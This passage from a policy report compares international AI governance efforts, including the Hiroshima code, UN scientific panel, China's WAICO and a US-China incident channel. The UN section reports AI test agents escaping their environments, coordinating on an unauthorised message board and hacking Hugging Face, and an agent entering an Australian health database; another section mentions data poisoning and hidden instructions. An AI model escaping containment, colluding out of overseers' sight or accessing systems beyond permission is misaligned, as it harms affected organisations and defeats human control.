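Countries that join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group support "the spirit" of the process, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025). They don't have to pass a law or make their companies report. The group's 2026 action plan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) consists of workshops, training courses, websites and studies of how different countries' rules fit together, all voluntary. The plan could help a government with few AI specialists,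 but it puts little pressure on developers.

Membership doesn't guarantee that a country's companies can file a report. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries whose organisations were not eligible, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, so the eligibility rule may exclude a developer with something to report.

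### Security advice from the cyber agencies

Four weeks after the code, on 27 November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart, CISA, published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Cyber agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, including those of Chile, Nigeria, Singapore and every G7 member. Like the code, the guidelines are voluntary, but they are narrower, covering how to protect an AI system from attackers.

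The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. Developers should anticipate how someone might attack the system, for instance by slipping corrupted examples into its training data or hiding instructions in a document it will read. They should also check suppliers' software and data, protect the model's weights, prepare for incidents and monitor the system after release. The guidelines are closer to a work plan for engineers than the Hiroshima code, which calls for an "appropriately secure environment" for weights.

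The agencies set up no reporting or inspection. But Britain used the guidelines as a basis for a code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned that code into a technical specification a few months later. A buyer can write a specification into a contract, which gives the advice some legal force without a new law.

### Whether voluntary codes lead to law

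Supporters of voluntary codes argue that they help prepare for legislation, because governments can agree on them quickly, companies get used to the practices, and lawmakers can later make some of those practices compulsory. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, treat the Hiroshima texts as a step towards a common framework for the G7.

The EU is a good test because three of its members belong to the G7 and it now has binding rules on the same subject. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Companies don't have to sign this code, but they must obey the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model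 trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of them.

The two codes share many subjects, including outside testing, the security of model weights and incident reports, but the EU version is far more specific. Under Action 4 of the Hiroshima code, a developer works towards reporting incidents, whereas the EU code requires a first report to regulators within two days if the developer's model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

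The dates make it doubtful that the voluntary Hiroshima code led to similar legal duties in the EU. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted to add duties for foundation models in June 2023, four months before the G7 published its code. Some of the influence has run from the EU to the Hiroshima process. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies' Hiroshima reports cite EU legislation as informing their approach. The Hiroshima process may have given the drafters of the EU code some shared vocabulary, but the EU would probably have written such rules without it.

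Critics fear that voluntary codes give governments an excuse not to legislate. In November 2023, weeks after endorsing the Hiroshima code, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the EU AI Act's planned duties for foundation models with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They suggested that these codes could follow the Hiroshima principles. The attempt failed, and negotiators kept binding rules in the version of the Act they agreed in December.

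Japan, which led the Hiroshima process, passed an AI law in 2025 that relies on cooperation and contains no penalties for companies. Britain and the United States still have no general law on frontier models. Perhaps this would be true even without the Hiroshima code, since both governments had their own reasons to avoid such a law. The code has coexisted with strict rules in Europe and very light ones elsewhere, so it seems to have had little effect on how strictly governments regulate AI.

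The EU's AI Act applies even to companies that don't take part in the voluntary system. Meta and xAI have not answered the OECD's questions, but both have to comply with the Act if they offer their models in Europe, even though Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

### The code on the six design features

| Design feature | The Hiroshima code |
|---|---|
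| Membership | The G7 wrote it, and 66 countries and regions support the process. Companies choose whether to take part. |
| Legal force | None. |
| Object covered | "Advanced AI systems", with no threshold of capability or compute. |
| Checking | The OECD checks that a report is complete. Nobody has the task of checking that it is true. |
| Consequences of a breach | The OECD may remove the company from its list. |
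| Revision | The G7 calls the code a "living document" and can change it without ratification. The OECD rewrote the questionnaire in 2026. |

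## The United Nations panel and dialogue

All 193 member states of the United Nations can take part in its work on AI, including the many that were not in the G7 or at Bletchley. The UN has created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI. Neither has the power to examine a company's models, and the United States objects to both.

### The advisory body of 2023

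On 26 October 2023, Guterres appointed 39 people to a High-level Advisory Body on AI and asked them to recommend how states should govern the technology together. They came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups in every region, and served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

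The panel's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none.

The advisory body made seven recommendations. It called for a scientific panel to give governments a shared understanding of AI, and a policy dialogue twice a year to help them find common ground. It also proposed an exchange on technical standards, a training network, a fund for poorer countries, a framework for data and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

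The members considered an international agency but did not recommend one at that stage. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, they wrote, states might need a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce. But they set no measurable threshold for creating an agency, so a government that opposes one can always say that the risks are not yet serious enough.

### From a compact to a resolution

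Governments committed to creating the panel and the dialogue almost at once, in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that they adopted on 22 September 2024. Spain and Costa Rica then led eleven months of talks on the details. The General Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*.

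No country asked for a vote that day. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the consensus sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. It said the group had been flexible in the negotiations but still expected help building AI skills and a real part in the decisions.

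Governments reached agreement partly by committing themselves to less. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* compares the resolution with the previous draft, under which governments would have negotiated a declaration on the priorities of AI governance. In the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will instead hold consultations to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments normally negotiate every line of a declaration, and critics can later cite it against them, whereas a common understanding might be only a few paragraphs in a summary.

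### How the panel works

The telecommunications agency ITU, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

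The panel must publish an annual report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It can also issue short briefs on single topics. Its reports should be useful to policymakers without telling them which policy to choose. The panel may not deal with military AI, and its terms give it no right to see AI models, company records or government test results.

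Governments choose the panel's members but leave the writing to them. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Britain urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help with skills and equipment, as a core issue. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

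### The panel's first findings

The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, less than five months after its term began. The report covered both the opportunities and the risks of AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions, and stressed an urgent need for guardrails. All five authors belong to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI rules based on human rights and had lobbied the advisory body for a panel of this kind, so they may have picked out the findings closest to their own concerns. Even so, the panel clearly covers a wider subject than the International AI Safety Report, which concentrates on the risks of general-purpose models.

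In September the panel addressed a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described how a swarm of agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked the platform. The research group METR had put the number of agents at about 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack.

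This brief came out about two months after the attack, which is quick for the UN. It also shows how much the panel depends on others. Much of what outsiders know about the incident comes from reports that OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood published on 26 August. The panel could explain those findings to 193 governments, many of which have nobody to read technical reports, but it had no right to inspect OpenAI's logs to check whether anything was missing.

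Another brief, published the day before a UN summit in Barbados in November, covered how AI models perform much worse in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. Laboratories tend to neglect this problem. The panel recommended that countries test models in their own languages to find out where they fail. A health ministry could do this with a published model or an ordinary subscription, without a developer's permission, so the panel's lack of access matters much less here.

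### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Governments, companies, academics and campaign groups took part. At the meeting, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for AI training, a fund for AI in developing countries and an initiative on AI's environmental costs.

He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This can't be literally true, because UNESCO's member states, nearly every country in the world, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the General Assembly had debated AI several times. He may have meant the kind of initiative that the advisory body counted in 2024, when 118 countries belonged to none. If so, the Dialogue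 brought in most of the countries that the summits, the G7 and similar groups had left out.

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Protecting children from harm by AI was one of its recurring themes, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij's analysis for New York University's Center on International Cooperation. De Mooij argues that the UN draws its legitimacy from including everyone, but that this also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Child protection fits his argument because hardly any government will speak against it, and it doesn't require governments to settle who may inspect an American laboratory.

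The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs will have to produce the common understandings that the General Assembly asked for. De Mooij thinks the work between the two meetings will decide whether the co-chairs succeed.

### Why the United States objects

The United States used to lead on AI at the UN. In March 2024, under President Biden, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which passed without a vote. The Trump administration reversed this policy. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

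The United States therefore insisted on a recorded vote when Guterres presented his list of panel members in February 2026. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic competition. According to Shorouk News, she also complained that the selection had not been transparent. She said her country would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

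The American worry is inaccurate as a description of the panel, which summarises research and may not recommend policy, let alone regulate anybody. It makes more sense as a prediction. Kratsios warned the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The advisory body that proposed the panel treated it as an early step and left open the possibility of a later agency with enforcement powers, so a government that never wants such an agency has a reason to object to the panel.

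Kratsios was speaking on 23 September, at the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which had called the meeting, argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyber-attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation. He said the opposing view would help "certain major powers" keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

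The United States is still willing to discuss AI risks in some settings. In the same month, it reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. In talks between two governments, Washington has a say over every topic, whereas in the General Assembly it has one vote in 193.

### The committee vote of November 2026

Two months later a draft resolution from Russia divided the members much more evenly. It came before the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

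72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that the draft's title presented it as support for the work of the panel and the Dialogue. The draft's 13 points affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI and called for the protection of human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The draft also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, called for wider access for developing countries, and left out military uses, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

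| Decision | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of the panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | Adopted without a vote | – | – |
| Appointment of the panel's members, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Russian draft in the Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

*UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release of 25 November, while Russian outlets report 42. EconoTimes also dates the vote to 25 November, but Russia's UN mission dates it to 24 November, and Sputnik reported the result shortly before midnight New York time that day.

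The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions there had begun. Britain said the need for a vote showed that the text lacked consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

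Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate any existing process. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft had won over countries that want to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them. He accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions, and said their resistance was strongest on technology sharing and development aid. Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules.

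Brazil, China, India and Mexico also voted for the draft, though Mexico asked other members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries would need to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

The 57 votes against are a poor measure of opposition to the UN's role in AI. The EU's members welcomed the panel in February, then voted in November against a text presented as supporting it. They objected to this draft, its timing and perhaps its sponsor. The United States opposed the panel itself, and only Paraguay sided with it in February. But the November vote does show disagreement over access to technology, which many developing countries want the UN to promote. Western governments had accepted the panel more easily because it was meant to provide only knowledge.

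The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Even if it passes, it will not be binding, because the Assembly can only recommend action to states on a subject like this.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, the day before the committee vote, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The guest list included government ministers, AI executives, heads of safety institutes and members of the scientific panel. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers left military AI off the agenda.

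At the end of the day Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called on governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". They wanted it ready within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) notes. It would include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
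- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- reports across borders when a serious incident occurs
- help for countries that cannot do these things alone

Three days before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Countries could use the framework to build their own systems for AI safety. Guterres likewise said he wanted national approaches that fit together, not a single model for everyone.

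The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and there was none. The closing declaration was the hosts' own appeal, and the Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to anything. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion for his AI fund, but the declaration named no donors. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline Guterres set.

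The framework's most ambitious element is independent oversight of advanced models. A voluntary framework could help a government write such oversight into law. But if neither the United States nor China uses it, other governments will have a common method for overseeing models they cannot examine.

Mottley suggested buyers might have some power of their own. She agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale. President Macron, speaking by video, similarly wanted access to markets to depend on accepting the principles of his Paris Call, which by then had the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

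Barbados has fewer than 300,000 inhabitants, so a company could decline to sell there. A hundred countries that set the same condition would be harder to ignore, and the UN is one of the few places where they could agree on it. But this kind of kill switch would only stop people in Barbados from using the model, and would do nothing against an agent that attacked the bank from servers abroad.

### Universal membership and access to laboratories

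Countries without a frontier developer still face the risks. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Many countries are less prepared than Australia. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. The UN can bring these countries into the discussion, explain the research to them and perhaps raise money for training. No other arrangement from 2023 does this for so many of them.

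The UN's weakness is that it learns about frontier models last. Developers let Britain's AISI test some of them before release, but are unlikely to offer the UN panel the same access, partly because the panel represents so many countries, including rivals. A company that fears theft or misuse of an unreleased model would rather show it to one friendly government than to experts appointed by 193 governments.

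The panel might avoid this problem by working with the state institutes, which could pass on results that are safe to share. It would then depend on what the institutes and the developers chose to disclose, and most developing countries would still learn about the models at second or third hand. Such information may be good enough for questions about jobs, schools, languages or children, but it would usually come too late for a decision on whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

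### The United Nations on the six design features

| Design feature | The UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all 193 member states. The United States opposes both bodies. |
| Legal force | None for states or companies. General Assembly resolutions govern only how the two bodies work. |
| Object covered | AI in general, except military uses. |
| Checking | The panel assesses published research. It has no right to examine a model or a country's conduct. |
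| Consequences of a breach | None, since neither body imposes duties on states or companies. |
| Revision | The General Assembly can change both mandates with a new resolution. The panel chooses the topics of its briefs. |

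## China's initiative and its new organisation

China supports the UN's panel and dialogue, but it has also set up its own organisation. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Two months later China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

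### The initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN sent Guterres the text five days later (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven suggestions, most of them about what countries and developers "should" do. It is not binding, and because China wrote it alone, no other government had to agree to the wording.

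The second suggestion, on sovereignty, is that suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". A government could cite this against foreign meddling in an election, or against a foreign chatbot that answers questions about banned political subjects.

China wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It calls for open-source technology, help for developing countries and a stronger voice for them in making the rules. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China does not name the United States here, but the US government had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and announced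 tighter rules the day before Xi's speech.

The initiative also proposes testing AI systems and grading them by risk, with different rules for each grade, but it does not define the grades or name anyone to assign them. Under the initiative, developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and that others can review, monitor and trace it. The initiative does not explain how to combine this with its call for open source, which is difficult because a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer control or trace every copy.

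### Agreement and disagreement with Bletchley

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later. Like China's initiative, the declaration calls for AI that serves people, safety tests and international cooperation. Both texts also warn of misuse and the loss of human control, favour helping developing countries, and accept that national policies will differ.

The Chinese initiative and the Bletchley Declaration differ most in the dangers they emphasise. At Bletchley, governments concentrated on frontier AI and warned of catastrophic harm, especially through cyber-attacks and biotechnology. The Chinese initiative covers AI in general and never mentions frontier models or catastrophes. It warns about terrorists, extremists and organised crime without describing what they might do. It also covers military AI, which the Bletchley Declaration leaves out, and asks major countries in particular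 to be prudent with it.

The Bletchley Declaration also contains nothing about technology blocs, trade restrictions or open source, so China could sign it without giving up its position on any of them.

China's initiative supported discussions at the UN about establishing "an international institution to govern AI", while the governments at Bletchley planned only more meetings and research. This was fairly close to the position of Guterres, who had spoken in favour of an AI agency in June. But China did not propose giving the institution inspectors, and its emphasis on sovereignty would make it awkward for China to let foreign officials into its laboratories.

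### From the proposal to the signing

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, about an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The article described the organisation as already launched, but governments did not sign the founding agreement until almost a year later.

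The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was signed on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. WAICO is to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not a UN body, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

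RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main functions for WAICO: harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO is also meant to widen access to AI and promote safe and ethical uses. RCC brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet countries, six of which are founding members of WAICO.

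Neither account describes WAICO's governing bodies, voting rules or budget, which will largely determine how independent it is. The 2023 initiative favoured decisions by consensus. If WAICO works that way, every member, including China, will have a veto. If China pays most of the costs, it will have influence under any voting rule.

The two accounts also do not mention any task of checking. Both are short, but a power to inspect AI laboratories would have been the most remarkable part of the agreement, so the Chinese ministry and RCC are unlikely to have both left it out.

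The agreement is a treaty, which gives WAICO a firmer legal basis than the Bletchley summits or the Hiroshima code have. But a treaty can create an organisation without obliging its members to do anything about the safety of their AI systems, and the ministry mentions no such duty in its account. The ministry calls all the signatories founding members but does not say whether they still have to ratify the agreement.

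### Who joined

The 29 founding members include ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The car and technology site Supercar Blondie published *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, which has a full list that matches these numbers. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and South Africa.

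Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37 countries, a little under a fifth of the UN's membership.

Of the 29 founders, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States, Britain, Japan, India and every EU country are missing from the list. WAICO therefore includes many countries that the early summits left out, but China is the only one of the 37 whose companies compete with the leading American developers. If WAICO adopted safety rules for frontier models, they would apply mainly to China, its host.

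### The promotional half of the IAEA

Besides its inspections, the IAEA trains hospital staff in radiotherapy and helps countries use radiation to sterilise insect pests. WAICO's known functions resemble this assistance work. It could train engineers, help a ministry adapt an open-source model to local languages, or agree standards that let a country change suppliers without rebuilding its software.

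The IAEA, however, attaches conditions to its help, and its Board can suspend that help or ask for material back. WAICO could stop a training course but could not take back a published model, so any conditions would have to be in place before a developer released the weights.

An organisation that begins by promoting a technology, as WAICO does, can gain other powers later. The IAEA started with limited inspections and gained wider ones only with the NPT. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the NPT, whereas neither the United States nor its main allies belong to WAICO.

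### What China wants from it

Chinese officials present WAICO as a service to poorer countries. At the launch, Xi described it as an answer to the call of developing countries, the "Global South". He also warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At a later summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, he proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform.

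Some members agree. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. RCC called it a step towards balanced rules that take account of countries still building up their digital capacity. These statements were made in an early period of goodwill by the president of a founding member and a regional body, so they are better evidence of what members hope to receive than of what WAICO can deliver.

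Sceptics see a contest over who sets the rules. Outlook Business described the proposal as China's bid to challenge American influence. Common standards agreed in Shanghai might also benefit Chinese suppliers, and countries that build on Chinese open-source models may later buy Chinese cloud services to run them.

The two readings are compatible, since a cheap model that a hospital in Zambia can adapt is useful to the hospital and also increases China's influence. If WAICO's members want a standard that would harm a Chinese company, China's response will be a better test of its intentions. Membership is another test, since China objected to exclusive groups in 2023. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states, so at least formally it is not exclusive.

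### The dialogue with the United States

China confirmed in May 2026, around the time of Trump's state visit, that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The two countries had held one earlier meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

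Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American interest in talks as a sign of fear, especially after the launch of WAICO. But Beijing had confirmed the dialogue two months before the launch, which is evidence against this reading. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought instead that Trump was willing to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

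The first round of the China-US AI dialogue took place in the United States in September, as part of wider trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

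Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the difference in wording probably does not change what the channel covers. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government's own text did not use it.

### November in Shenzhen

Bessent described American hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is much easier than sharing models, because American testers could explain how they build a cyber range without giving Chinese officials access to an unreleased system.

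Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that it was good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what these would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech site iDNES.cz. Bessent also described an understanding on military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements did not include it.

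On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A dialogue between two governments fits that position because it gives no authority to anyone else. United Daily News reported that the next formal round would take place on 27 November.

The two governments have promised little beyond talking. Neither has agreed to limit its models, let in the other's testers or report an incident within a set time. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements before the Shenzhen meeting did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

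Washington has also not promised to relax its chip restrictions, which China opposes. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Why a warning line is not an agency

The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 is the obvious precedent. American and Soviet leaders had struggled to exchange messages quickly during the Cuban missile crisis, and the hotline let them communicate faster. It did not reduce either side's arsenal or allow either to inspect the other.

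An AI channel could prevent a similar misunderstanding. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders. According to The Straits Times, he thought it unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A quick call might keep the affected country from retaliating.

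But the victim would also have to believe the caller. A government that had ordered the attack could claim that its agents had escaped from a test, and the channel provides no inspector to check that claim. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim had noticed anything and included details that helped to stop the agents, such as the addresses of the servers they were using.

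A multilateral body can give countries rights that a private channel between two governments does not. Under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, for example, a member must notify the countries an accident may affect. The US-China channel gives no such right to other countries, such as Australia, whose government database an OpenAI agent entered in 2026.

The small membership is also an advantage. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the two governments can set up a hotline without waiting for 193 countries to agree on a text. An AI hotline could work alongside an international agency, as the 1963 US-Soviet hotline did with the IAEA.

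### WAICO and the US-China channel on the six design features

| Design feature | WAICO | US-China dialogue and channel |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 37 signatories by the end of July 2026, without the United States. | Two governments. |
| Legal force | A treaty creates the organisation. Published accounts mention no duties on AI safety. | None. Each government issued its own statement. |
| Object covered | AI in general, especially standards, open source and access. | "Incidents", which neither government has defined, and AI's risks and benefits. |
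| Checking | No inspection among its published functions. | None. Each side decides what to tell the other. |
| Consequences of a breach | None in the published accounts. | None stated. |
| Revision | The published accounts give no procedure. | The two governments can agree on changes at any meeting. |

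## The Council of Europe treaty and the declaration on military AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a human rights treaty that leaves out national defence. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States first presented in February 2023, deals only with armed forces and is not binding. The treaty was still not in force in December 2026. Neither text provides for international inspectors.

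### A treaty drafted in public

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, is separate from the EU and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. After a preparatory committee reported in December 2021, the Council's ministers asked a second committee to write a treaty on AI. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, joined the talks. Sixty-eight representatives of companies and campaign groups took part as observers.

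The committee published drafts during 2023, so outsiders could see some of what governments disagreed about. The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 still contained several versions of one sentence in the preamble. One version called for AI that is "lawful, ethical, non-discriminatory, accountable, safe and transparent", and another listed human oversight and technical robustness. The preamble that the Council of Europe (2024) published includes neither list and mentions only the "trustworthiness" of AI systems.

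The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Its drafters took the Hiroshima code into account and drew on the Bletchley Declaration, so these voluntary texts of 2023 had some influence on the binding treaty.

### What a party has to do

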